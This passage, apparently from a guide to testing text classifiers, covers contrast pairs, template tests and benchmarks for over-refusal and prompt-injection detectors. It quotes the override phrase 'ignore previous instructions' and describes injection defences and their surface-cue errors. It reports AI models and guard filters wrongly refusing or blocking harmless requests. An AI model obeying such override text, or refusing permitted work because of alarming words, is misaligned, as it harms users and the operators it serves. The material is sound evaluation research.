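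UNMASK also finds only cues that a line of code can describe. It can count words or compare lengths, but Ravuru and Srivastava note that it can't detect reliance on topic or style. For instance, it wouldn't show whether the shop's sorter treats every cheerful tone as a sign of satisfaction, which would explain an error on "Great, another week without my parcel". A full run on MNLI cost less than ten dollars in language model fees, so the shop can afford to try it on its own mail, but someone will still have to write test mails for the cues it can't detect.

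## Building test pairs on both sides of a boundary

A contrast pair needs an edit that changes the correct label but keeps the cues. A sorter that relies on those cues will give both texts the same label, so it will get one wrong. UNMASK's edits do the opposite, removing a cue and keeping the correct label.

### Writing a pair

The shop begins with one clause of its codebook, such as the rule that a broken promise counts as a complaint even if the customer dismisses it. Someone picks a real message the clause applies to and makes the smallest edit that changes the correct label. They also make a control edit of similar size that doesn't change it.

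| Version | Text | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "You promised the parcel for Tuesday and it came on Thursday. No problem for me." | complaint |
| Edited | "You promised the parcel for Tuesday and it came on Tuesday. No problem for me." | other |
| Control | "You promised the parcel for Tuesday and it came on Friday. No problem for me." | complaint |

Both edits replace one weekday with another. A sorter that reacts to "promised" will mark all three mails as complaints, and one that reacts to "No problem" will mark none. If the label changes for the control as well as for the edited mail, the sorter may just be unstable.

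The edit shouldn't add a cue for the new label. If "The replacement lamp works" becomes "The replacement lamp doesn't work", a sorter that only checks for negations will get both right. The shop also needs pairs where the satisfied customer's message contains the negation, like "I can't complain" and "I must complain".

Two people then label all the versions, mixed with other mails in random order, without seeing the sorter's answers or the writer's intended labels. The shop discards any pair they dispute, but it should still review the discarded pairs because some will point to a missing rule in the codebook.

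### Scoring the pairs

Pair consistency is the share of contrast pairs in which the sorter labels both texts correctly. Suppose the shop has 100 pairs, and the sorter labels 92 originals and 78 edited texts correctly, with both correct in 72 pairs. The other cells of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Edited text right | Edited text wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 72 | 20 | 92 |
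| **Original wrong** | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| **Total** | 78 | 22 | 100 |

Pair consistency is 72%. It couldn't be higher than 78%, because only 78 edited texts are right. It couldn't be lower than 70% either, because the sorter made 8 errors on originals and 22 on edited texts, and even if all 30 fell in different pairs, 70 pairs would remain without an error. In general, if *a* and *b* are the two accuracies,

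max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ pair consistency ≤ min(a, b)

Because there are only two labels, the sorter must have given both texts the same label in the 26 pairs (20 + 6) where it got exactly one right. In the 2 pairs where it got both wrong, it changed the label in the wrong direction. So in 26 of the 28 failed pairs, the edit didn't change the sorter's label.

A sorter that ignored the edits would be easy to spot because its pair consistency would be 0. If it got 92 of the 100 originals right, it would get only the edited versions of the other 8 right, so it would never get both texts in a pair right. Its accuracy on the originals, the figure the shop would normally look at, would still be 92%. Flipping a coin for each text gives a pair consistency of about 25%, so a much lower result is a sign that the sorter ignores the edits.

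The controls help interpret the 74 pairs in which the label changed. If the sorter changed its label on only 3 of 100 controls, it was mostly reacting to meaning. If it changed its label on 40, much of its apparent success could be luck.

The result also has a margin of error. For a pair consistency *p* measured on *n* pairs, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 200 pairs and a score of 72%, this is about 6 points in either direction. With 100 pairs it is about 9 points, and reducing it to 3 would take roughly 860 pairs. *n* counts pairs, not texts, and five edits of the same mail give less information than five different mails. The score doesn't estimate performance on ordinary mail, because the shop deliberately chose difficult cases.

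### Where the method comes from, and what it found

Linguists have long used minimal pairs, two words that differ in a single sound, to show that the sound affects meaning. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to ten datasets. Researchers who knew each dataset well listed the phenomena it was supposed to test, then took texts from its test set and edited them to test those phenomena. For most datasets an edit took one to three minutes, so a thousand edits took 17 to 50 hours.

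Gardner and colleagues advise against looking at a model's answers while writing edits, because the edits then tend to target that model's peculiarities. They do allow trying a handful of early edits to see which phenomena to focus on.

The table gives results for four of the datasets, in percent. A set counts as consistent only if the model gets the original and every edited version right.

| Task (dataset) | Original test set | Edited texts | Consistent sets |
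|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| For or against a claim (PERSPECTRUM) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions on a passage (BoolQ) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Order of two events (MATRES) | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |

The BoolQ sets contain almost five edited versions each, which makes consistency harder to achieve than with pairs. The IMDb figure is slightly below the formula's minimum of 78.0%, so the accuracy on originals must come from a somewhat different set of reviews. But a value this close to the minimum suggests that the model rarely got both versions of a review wrong, and that it typically erred by giving both versions the same label.

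The edited texts might have been harder than the originals. Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on four datasets, with nobody labelling their own edits. Their accuracy fell by only 0.4 points on IMDb and 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM. On Quoref, which asks who or what a passage refers to, it fell by 6.8 points, compared with 15.1 for the model. Part of the model's drop on Quoref may come from the difficulty of the texts.

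Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had crowd workers revise film reviews so that the opposite label applied, the text stayed coherent and nothing changed unnecessarily. One worker changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10". Another changed "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic". Kaushik and colleagues wanted the revised reviews partly as training data, but the reviews also work as a test. A simple word-based classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews scored 80.0% on other originals and 51.0% on revised reviews, which is about chance. BERT, trained on the same reviews, only fell from 87.4% to 82.2%.

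After training on the full SNLI dataset for natural language inference, BERT labelled 90.4% of the original sentence pairs correctly, but only 54.3% of the pairs in which a worker had rewritten the premise to change the label.

The same rewritten premises show what happens to a model that ignores the edit. Kaushik and colleagues trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. It scored 69.0% on the originals and 15.4% with the new premises, far below the 33% expected from guessing. Each original had two rewritten premises, one for each of the other labels, and the classifier gave the same answer for all three versions because the hypothesis didn't change. An answer that was right for the original was wrong for both rewritten versions, and one that was wrong for the original was right for exactly one of them. The expected accuracy with the new premises is therefore (100 − 69.0) / 2 = 15.5%,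 close to the measured 15.4%.

### Templates

Writing pairs by hand is slow. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and tool that generate many test texts from a template. For example, a program can fill each slot in "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" from a word list and produce every combination, including "I didn't love the food" and "I can't say I like the flight".

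CheckList has three types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple texts with known labels, like those from the template. An invariance test makes a label-preserving edit, such as replacing one place name with another, and checks that the prediction stays the same. A directional test makes an edit with a predictable effect. For instance, adding "You are lame." to a tweet to an airline shouldn't make the measured sentiment more positive. Invariance and directional tests don't need labelled texts, because they only compare the model's answers before and after the edit.

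Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial sentiment services on sentences built from a template, such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", which should be labeled positive or neutral. Microsoft's and Amazon's services failed on all of them, and Google's failed on 90.4%. BERT failed on 84.8% and RoBERTa on 7.2%, although their accuracy on an ordinary sentiment test set was similar (92.7% and 94.8%). Sentences from one template are so alike that a model that gets one wrong may get them all wrong. A 100% failure rate can therefore come from a single weakness that rarely shows up in real text.

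### What recent models do

Strong language models now get perfect scores on some contrast tests. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) tests misogyny detection in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, with minimal pairs that contrast using a slur with mentioning or condemning it. Simple classical models scored between 0.68 and 0.93, and their pair consistency never exceeded 0.82. A strong, correctly prompted language model got a perfect score, so the pairs can be used to separate weak models from strong ones but no longer to rank the strongest.

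A model can answer a logic question correctly and still contradict itself when the question is reformulated. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) groups reformulations of the same question into families and counts a family as consistent only if the model's answers don't contradict each other. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini both got 98.9% of the base questions right, but their family consistency was 86.6% and 60.3%. Turning on reasoning raised the smaller model's consistency to 85.4% and didn't change the larger one's. Most of the larger model's remaining inconsistency was on questions about quantifiers such as "all" and "some". Without those questions, GPT-5.4 with reasoning reached 97.7%. Codebook rules for labelling text also use quantifiers, although the paper didn't test labelling.

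### Edits from spelling to negation

Otmakhova and colleagues cover more tasks with FLUKE. Its 17 kinds of edit range from swapped letters to changes in sentence structure, negation and dialect. Each task has around 100 edited texts for each kind, most of them written by GPT-4o. A program discarded edits that changed too many characters, and for the four classification tasks, four people checked whether each text had the intended change and was still fluent. Annotators then labelled the edited texts without seeing the original labels.

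Their score is the percentage of texts for which the model's correctness changed:

U = (100 / N) × Σ |mᵢ − oᵢ|

Here *oᵢ* is 1 if the model labels original text *i* correctly and 0 if not, and *mᵢ* is the same for the edited text. For the shop's 100 pairs, U would be 26, from the 20 pairs where the model gets only the original right and the 6 where it gets only the edited text right. The 2 pairs where it gets both wrong count as stable. U therefore doesn't replace pair consistency, since a model that is always wrong gets a perfect score of 0.

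The table gives average values of U for five kinds of edit. The averages cover eight models for the first four tasks and five models for the last two. The final column shows GPT-5 alone.

| Task | Spelling | Capitals | Active to passive | Casual style | Negation | Negation, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names | 5.0 | 11.5 | 7.7 | 8.8 | 7.4 | 10.5 |
| Resolving pronouns | 5.5 | 7.6 | 26.2 | 15.8 | 24.4 | 22.4 |
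| Contradictions in dialogue | 4.5 | 3.1 | 6.6 | 7.2 | 30.0 | 25.0 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 2.1 | 2.5 | 6.8 | 5.5 | 19.1 | 16.7 |
| School mathematics | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 7.0 |
| Following instructions | 5.8 | 9.1 | 9.8 | 11.0 | 23.2 | 23.0 |

Negation caused the most trouble in four of the six tasks, but the effect of other edits depended heavily on the task. Switching a sentence from active to passive affected performance on pronouns far more than on film reviews. The shop therefore can't assume that an edit that is harmless in someone else's test will be harmless for its mail.

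Each figure is based on about 100 texts, so small differences mean little. For example, GPT-5's 16.7 for film reviews has a 95% interval from 10.5 to 25.4. The negation column also mixes two kinds of failure, because negation changed the correct label in only 53% of the reviews and 41% of the dialogues. A model could have a high U because it ignored negations that changed the correct label, or because it reacted to ones that didn't. For its own tests, the shop should report label-changing and label-preserving edits separately.

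Larger models improved mainly on superficial edits. In the mathematics task, U for spelling fell from 10 to 2 between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and stayed there at 405 billion. For negation, it fell from 22 to 17, then rose to 18. Telling GPT-5 in the prompt what kind of edit the text contained didn't help consistently either.

### Tolerating noise and ignoring a changed task

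In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) used programming problems to study both noise that a model should tolerate and edits that it should act on. They took 50 problems from the coding practice website LeetCode and had six models write Python solutions after up to ten successive edits. One series of edits deleted words, another changed a single decisive word at each step, such as "max" to "min", and a third replaced ordinary words with obscure technical ones. They ran each solution against the tests for the original problem, so passing after a decisive change suggests that the model had solved the old task.

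With 90% of the prompt deleted, 85% of solutions still passed. After a decisive word change, 46% still passed, and Ismailov and Asanova count the other 54% as having reacted to the change. Much of the tolerance for missing text came from the function name, which stayed in the prompt and often describes the task. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced it with the neutral name "solved", the pass rate fell to 65% after heavy deletion and to 34% after decisive word changes.

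The shop's mails have something similar in their subject lines. If an editor turns a complaint into a thank-you note but leaves "Complaint about my order" above it, the sorter may rely on the subject line. The editor has to check the whole mail for such leftovers, unless the shop wants to test the conflict between subject line and body.

The figures are rough. A program that fails the original tests may be broken rather than a correct solution to the new task, and about 8% to 15% of problems went unsolved even without edits, so 54% looks too high as a measure of correct adaptation. But Ismailov and Asanova acknowledge that some changed problems may have been compatible with the old tests, in which case passing them was not a mistake. They also describe each step as deleting 10% of the *remaining* words, which would remove only 65% of the text after ten steps, not 90%.

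Models with reasoning were no more responsive. Their pass rate was 1.6 points higher than that of the ordinary versions after decisive changes, which isn't statistically significant, and 4 points higher with obscure words. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and they had probably seen many of the solutions because LeetCode problems are so widely available. A model can't rely on that kind of recall when it labels new mail to a shop, so the results are better evidence for the general worry than for any particular error rate.

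### Weaknesses of test pairs

Small edits can produce odd texts. In the parcel example, "No problem for me" sounds strange once the parcel has arrived on time. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, criticise most methods, manual and automated, for making simplistic changes, and propose looser edits that read more naturally. But a looser edit changes more things at once, which makes it harder to tell what the model reacted to.

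Editing can also introduce artifacts. Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT could tell revised reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. A word-based classifier trained on revised reviews scored 91.2% on other revised reviews, compared with 80.0% when trained and tested on originals. The workers had apparently used more predictable vocabulary than the original reviewers. "Great", "good" and "best" were among the words they most often inserted to make a review positive. A sorter that relies on such words could label many of these pairs correctly without understanding the rest of the text. The shop can reduce the problem by editing in both directions, from "complaint" to "other" and back, and by checking whether a simple word-count classifier gets the edited texts right.

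Test writers may also miss the same cases that the model gets wrong. Someone who never thinks of sarcasm won't write a sarcastic pair, so the tests won't reveal the sorter's weakness there. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that filling a template's slots still depends on the user's creativity, so CheckList can use a language model to suggest words. They also list capabilities to test, including negation, names and the order of events. In a user study, people with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it.

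Several writers will probably find more boundary cases than one writer would. When two workers revised the same film review, they both changed only 25.5% of the positions that at least one of them changed. But no number of writers can cover every case, and Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". Failing a pair shows that the model has the boundary wrong at that point, but passing it doesn't show how the model will label other texts.

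A language model can write hundreds of pairs in minutes, but it can mislabel them, as the human audit of UNMASK's edits showed. Ismailov and Asanova had Claude Sonnet 4 write the decisive word changes and then tested the same model on them. They report no human check that each change altered the task. In FLUKE, the people who checked the edits accepted 73% of the negation edits but only 50% of those that replaced a simple word with one containing a prefix or suffix.

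Otmakhova and colleagues checked whether tests written by GPT-4o favour GPT-4o. For each kind of edit, they compared how many of GPT-4o's edits passed the human check with how stable its answers were, and found no clear relation. This is somewhat reassuring, but comparing whole categories could miss a bias within them. People throw out the edits GPT-4o got wrong, so the remaining texts are ones it wrote well, and these may also be easier for it to read. The shop could test for this by having a person write some pairs for the same clauses and comparing the sorter's scores on the two groups.

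## Testing filters on harmless text that contains alarming words

Suppose the shop adds a chat assistant to its website, with a guard model to screen incoming messages. One customer asks, "How do I kill the app's background process?" Another writes, "Your driver called my father an idiot." Both messages are harmless, but each contains a word that is common in dangerous or abusive text. If the guard model blocks them, those are two false positives. Researchers use the term over-refusal for cases where the assistant itself declines a harmless request.

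A test for wrongful blocks and refusals uses only harmless texts that contain alarming words, so every block or refusal is an error. A filter that let everything through would get a perfect score on this test, so the tester also needs harmful texts that look similar. A filter that relies on alarming words can also miss harmful text that contains none.

### XSTest

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions written by hand, 25 for each of ten types. Some types depend on the sense of a word or phrase, as in "execute a plan" or "kill time". Others have a harmless target, such as weeds in a garden, or a harmless setting, such as a video game. The rest ask for the definition of a crime, refer to historical events, ask about real discrimination against nonsensical groups or nonsensical discrimination against real ones, or request details about public institutions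 and fictional characters.

They then made 200 unsafe questions by making small edits to the harmless ones, for example changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". There are fewer unsafe questions because, in the four types about discrimination and privacy, each unsafe question is paired with two harmless ones.

The researchers read every response themselves because a refusal can take many forms. If a model called killing time at an airport unsafe but then suggested ways to pass the time there, they counted the response as a partial refusal.

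The 2023 test results are now dated. With Meta's original standing instructions, Llama 2 refused 38% of the harmless questions outright and another 21.6% partially. Without those instructions, the figures fell to 14% and 15.6%. A small Mistral model refused almost none of the harmless questions, but it also complied with more unsafe questions than any other model tested. A test with only harmless questions would have missed this.

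Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that models are too sensitive to particular words and phrases. This explains many of the refusals, but perhaps not all. Llama 2 refused 24 of the 25 questions with a harmless setting, even though it recognised the setting in most of them. GPT-4 refused 16 harmless questions outright, and 13 of those asked for private details of fictional characters, so it may have been reacting to the kind of request more than to any single word.

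### NotInject

Filters against prompt injection need their own test. In a prompt injection, an attacker adds instructions to a text to make the model abandon its task. The best-known example is "ignore previous instructions". But a customer can also use the word "ignore" harmlessly, for example when asking whether to ignore a warning on the order page.

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test set called NotInject from such words. They ranked all words by frequency, once in a collection of attacks and once in a collection of ordinary requests, and calculated the difference for each word:

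Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w)

R_b is the word's rank in the ordinary requests, and R_m is its rank in the attacks. A word that ranks 4,000th in ordinary requests and 50th in attacks gets a difference of 3,950, which marks it as typical of attacks. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise then removed words that had little to do with attacks, leaving 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 harmless sentences, 113 with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three, and the researchers checked them all by hand.

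In 2024, Meta's PromptGuard flagged 336 of the 339 NotInject texts. But it also flagged 73% of ordinary harmless texts, so trigger words were hardly its main problem. Their effect is clearer in another detector, ProtectAIv2, which flagged 14% of ordinary harmless texts and 43% of the NotInject texts.

Llama Guard 3 made only one error on NotInject, but it detected just 28% of injection attacks. It is a guard model for harmful content in general, and a model that misses most injections is unlikely to flag harmless text for containing the word "ignore".

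### Guard models in 2026

Lek, Mălan and colleagues ran eight guard models on NotInject in September 2026 (*Safety Reconstructed*, 2026). The table gives the share of harmless texts each model flagged, with the number of texts in brackets.

| Guard model | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 1.77% (2) | 5.31% (6) | 10.62% (12) |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% (0) | 0.88% (1) | 3.54% (4) |
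| WildGuard | 0.88% (1) | 0.88% (1) | 2.65% (3) |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 2.65% (3) |
| NemoGuard | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 1.77% (2) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 0.88% (1) |
| ShieldGemma | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 0% (0) |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 0% (0) |

Each percentage is based on 113 texts, so one error adds 0.88 percentage points. Granite's rise from 2 errors to 12 is probably real, since a difference that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. Qwen3Guard's rise from 0 to 4 is much weaker evidence, because a difference that large would occur by chance about 12% of the time. Even a model with no errors on 113 texts could have a true error rate of up to 2.6%. The three groups also contain different sentences, so something other than the number of trigger words may have made the third group harder.

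All eight models screen for harmful content in general, as Llama Guard 3 does, so NotInject is a fairly easy test for them. Lek and colleagues also tested them on the harmless prompts in PHTest, a set of automatically generated requests, such as one asking how to kill a mosquito. Error rates were much higher. The smaller of two Granite models flagged 72% of the prompts and the larger 27%. WildGuard flagged 23%, and Qwen3Guard between 20% and 32% depending on its size. Llama Guard 3 and 4 flagged 5% and 7%.

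The largest ShieldGemma model flagged only 2% of the PHTest prompts, but with the standard cut-off it apparently missed a great deal of harmful text. Its average F1 on six datasets that mix harmful and harmless texts was 35.7. The best model, LLaDA-Guard, averaged 84.9 and flagged 12% of the PHTest prompts. Lek and colleagues built LLaDA-Guard themselves, and it weighs how well a text fits the labels "safe" and "unsafe".

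### Tests that adapt to the model

XSTest has been public since 2023, so developers may have trained newer models on its questions or similar ones. In *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue that fixed tests become outdated for this reason, and they generate new prompts for each model instead.

OverBench, a collection of 450,000 prompts, was built using a small classifier trained to predict which prompts a model will refuse. For each prompt that the classifier expects the model to refuse, every token is scored by its contribution to the prediction, divided by how common the token is in English. GPT-4o-mini then writes a new, harmless prompt around the three highest-scoring tokens. If the classifier predicts that the model would probably refuse the new prompt too, that prompt is used in the next round. This process was carried out with 25 models.

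Larger Llama models refused less often than smaller ones, but larger Gemma and Qwen models refused more often. These rates don't estimate how often a model refuses ordinary harmless requests, because the method selects prompts that a model is likely to refuse. The method also relies on a language model to keep the prompts harmless, and Pu and colleagues could check only some of the 450,000 by hand. Because the method divides by frequency, very common words will rarely appear among the triggers even if a model reacts to them.

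### Quoting an insult without using it

The customer whose father was called an idiot mentions an insult, while a customer who writes "You idiots lost my parcel" uses one. Philosophers call this the use–mention distinction. It is especially important in counter-speech, where people answering hateful or false claims often have to repeat them.

In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers on harmful posts paired with replies that counter them. The longest run of words shared by a post and its reply averaged 3.4 words. Google's Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, rated 20% of the replies to hateful posts as toxic, and GPT-4 labelled 8.9% of them as hate speech. In a separate test, GPT-4 labelled 10.2% of replies correcting misinformation as misinformation.

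They also asked the models directly whether each reply used or mentioned the harmful words. When GPT-4 got this question wrong, it flagged the reply as harmful 15.8% of the time, compared with 4.5% when it got the question right. The two errors are clearly related, but some replies may be harder to read, which would cause both. Prompts that explained the distinction reduced the errors.

These models are at least two generations out of date, and a strong language model has since got a perfect score on the Hinglish slur pairs described earlier. But platforms often choose small classifiers as filters instead, because they have to process a lot of text cheaply. The hate-speech figures are also imprecise, with a margin of error of about 5 points on GPT-4's 8.9%.

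### How harmless wording becomes a trigger

Developers teach a chat model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals. Suppose one request asks the model to explain the steps for breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents. Only the breaking in and the stealing make it harmful, but the refusal is paired with the whole request, including "explain the steps", "filing cabinet" and "documents", and the example doesn't show which of these words mattered.

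In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call the leftover harmless wording a refusal trigger. To test whether it causes refusals, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful parts of the training requests and keep the rest. The example above became a request to access the cabinet legally and securely. GPT-4o also wrote three paraphrases of each harmless request, each further from the original wording.

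The researchers took a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused anything and trained it with a fifth of the weight on refusing harmful requests and four fifths on answering harmless ones. The table shows the share of harmless requests the model refused.

| Harmless request | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the leftover wording | 3.6% | 71.4% |
| Close paraphrase | 3.2% | 70.6% |
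| Looser paraphrase | 3.2% | 64.3% |
| Loosest paraphrase | 2.0% | 45.4% |

The model refused less often as the wording moved further from the training examples, as the explanation predicts. However, the loosest paraphrases also leave out details, and a vaguer request may look less suspicious for that reason alone. The model refused almost everything when the researchers trained it only on refusals, but that is weak evidence for triggers because the training included no examples of answering.

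Leftover words can't explain all the damage. When the harmless training examples were ordinary instructions, the same training led this model to refuse 96% of a set of school mathematics problems, none of which it had refused before. Those problems presumably share few words with requests to commit crimes. The model seems to have become much more likely to refuse in general, with trigger words adding to that effect.

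### The effect of single words

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured how much a single word contributes to a refusal. They took harmless prompts that a model had refused, replaced one word with a synonym that had no association with harm, and ran the prompts again. Across eight models, this reduced the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points. Replacing an unimportant word changed the rate by at most 2 points, so random variation or editing alone doesn't explain the larger drops. Since the synonyms didn't change the request or its correct label, the results show that many of the refusals depended on wording.

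In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues looked for the words that pushed one small Qwen model most strongly towards refusing. The top ten were mostly sexual terms, slurs and names of violent crimes. When they appended these unrelated words to 20 harmless prompts that the model had almost always answered, the refusal rate was 37 points higher than with neutral words.

This second result is harder to interpret. In 98.6% of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request. A person might also wonder what the writer wants if a recipe question ended in the name of a violent crime. The synonym experiment is better evidence of a shortcut, because replacing a word with a synonym doesn't change the text the way appending a word does.

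The strength of a word's effect also differed between models. The researchers ranked words by their effect in each model, and the other models' rankings had correlations of 0.36 to 0.76 with the Qwen model's ranking. So anyone who switches models can't assume that their old list of troublesome words still applies.

### Position and ordinary words as cues

Filters can also learn surface cues other than alarming words, such as where text appears in a prompt. In examples of prompt injection, the attack usually comes after a legitimate task, so a model can learn to treat whatever comes later as an attack. Li, Yu and colleagues tested this in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) by putting two harmless exam questions in one prompt. With a defence called StruQ, Llama 3 refused 6% of the questions placed first and 90% of those placed second. Without the defence, it refused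 0.5% and 4%, respectively.

Some of these refusals may be correct. StruQ trains a model to follow instructions in one field of the prompt and treat the other field as data, so the model was right not to answer the second question if it was in the data field. But if both questions were in the instruction field, the model treated a customer's second request as an attack simply because it came second.

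The same study also tested how trigger words affect injection detectors, using the 113 NotInject sentences that contain three trigger words. The cleanest comparison is with versions of these sentences that have the trigger words removed.

| Detector | Flagged with trigger words | Flagged without them |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
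| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Trigger words caused most of the errors for PromptGuard 2 and more than half of them for ProtectAIv2. The other three detectors still flagged many or most of the sentences without those words, so they must also have been reacting to something else.

LakeraGuard's 58.5% doesn't fit the earlier results. In 2024, Li and Liu counted only 42 errors for it across all 339 sentences. Even if all 42 had been on sentences with three trigger words, the error rate on those sentences would have been 37%. The service or its settings had probably changed since then. Li and colleagues also report a headline figure of up to 50 points for the effect of a single trigger word, but it comes from comparing different sets of texts, one of which has three trigger words per text.

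Even a word as ordinary as "you" can be a cue. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) compared language models with crowd workers who had rated 1.25 million comments under news articles. Among the comments that most of the workers considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without a second-person word and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of these two groups. Haiku labelled a sentence as toxic when it recommended "this awesome article" to "you", but not when "they" replaced "you".

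All seven language models in the study flagged too many comments with "you", and changing the pronouns alone had a large effect on the results. Some of these comments may really be a little hostile, since people who argue address each other more.

The bias also produced a false finding about online conversations. Replies deep in a thread address someone more often than opening comments do. In Haiku's labels, the share of toxic comments rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of replies, but in the crowd's labels it fell by 0.12 points. Rewriting "you" in the third person removed two thirds of the false rise.

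Showing Haiku the comment that each reply was responding to made the problem worse. Among replies, the difference between its trend and the crowd's grew from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level. The crowd workers had seen each comment alone, so their advantage did not come from context.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a filter with a low false positive rate can be wrong most of the time if harmful texts are rare. Suppose that one text in 1,000 is harmful, and that the filter has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 texts:

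- 100 are harmful, and the filter flags 95 of them.
- 99,900 are harmless, and the filter flags 999 of them.

The filter flags 1,094 texts in total, and only 95 of those flags are correct, or 8.7%. In general, if *π* is the share of harmful texts, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Better recall barely helps, since precision would still be only 9.1% if the filter caught all 100 harmful texts. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.095%, or one in roughly 1,050 harmless texts. A test with 339 texts is far too small to establish a rate that low. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need to run the filter on about 3,000 randomly chosen harmless texts without a false positive.

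As with the harmless mails that contained "complain", the false positive rate on messages with alarming words can be much higher than the overall rate. The shop therefore needs to test the filter on a random sample of its messages to estimate how many flags its staff will have to review. It also needs a separate test on messages with alarming words to find out how often the filter wrongly flags the customers who write them.

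### Filters in use

An early example of such errors comes from chess, where players routinely write about black attacking white. In *Are Chess Discussions Racist?* (2021), Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh ran two hate-speech classifiers on more than 680,000 comments from chess channels on YouTube. They read 1,000 of the comments that at least one classifier had flagged, and 82% contained no hate speech.

Chess vocabulary is a plausible cause, but the 82% doesn't prove it. If about one comment in 430 were hateful, a filter with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate would be wrong in 82% of its flags, even if it had no particular difficulty with chess. Replacing "black" and "white" with other colours and counting how many flags disappear would give better evidence.

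In November 2026, Meta staff complained about the company's AI moderation, although by Meta's own figure the AI made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers. The complaints and the figure could both be accurate. If human reviewers made 1,000 mistakes on some set of posts, the AI would make 870, but those 870 could be concentrated on particular groups, such as people who quote insults to object to them. The total also doesn't separate harmless posts taken down from harmful posts left up.

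A more optimistic view is that language models now work well if given a written policy. One proponent sells such a system, which is a reason to ask for test results. The perfect score on the slur pairs supports the optimistic view. But the prompts in Yue's study included the definitions the crowd workers used, and Haiku still reacted to "you". The tests of codebooks also showed that a model can have a definition in its prompt without applying it consistently.

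Before buying such a system, the shop could collect a few hundred harmless messages that contain "kill", "idiot" and similar words, along with harmful messages that closely resemble them. It should ask the vendor how many errors the system makes on each set, because a single accuracy figure could hide that the filter blocks too much or almost nothing.

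## Testing systems that extract facts from text

The shop's sorter chooses one label for each message. An extraction system makes several decisions and can get each one wrong separately. It has to find the words that name something (the span), give the span a type, link it to the right person or thing, and decide whether the text asserts it. Much of the recent evidence comes from medicine, because medical notes mention many illnesses that the patient doesn't have.

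Here is an invented sentence from a doctor's notes:

"Mrs Hale has a cough but denies chest pain; her father had diabetes, and Dr Reed wants a blood test to rule out anaemia."

| Decision | Correct result | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Span | The symptom is "chest pain". | The system picks out only "pain". |
| Type | The blood test is an investigation. | The system records it as a treatment. |
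| Link | The diabetes was her father's. | The system adds diabetes to Mrs Hale's own record. |
| Assertion | She denies chest pain, and Dr Reed is only considering anaemia. | The system records that she has both. |

The sentence names four conditions but attributes only the cough to Mrs Hale. A program that used names alone as its cue and recorded every condition as hers would have 100% recall and 25% precision. It would still get full marks on a test that scored only spans and types.

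### Mentions that aren't assertions

*Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes* (de Jesus, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on outpatient notes from a university hospital in Brazil. For each patient, the models had to mark 14 items as present or absent, such as stroke and angina in cardiology or fever and seizures in infectious disease. The best model, Qwen-32B, had a balanced accuracy of 0.89 in cardiology and 0.91 in infectious disease. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, the latter being the share of absent conditions that the model marks as absent.

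Many of the false positives came from conditions that a note mentioned hypothetically or as one of several possible diagnoses. Others came from complicated denials. In one example, a patient denies any family history of heart disease but then reports that a grandfather had a heart attack. Despite the denial, the heart attack belongs under family history, not among the patient's own illnesses.

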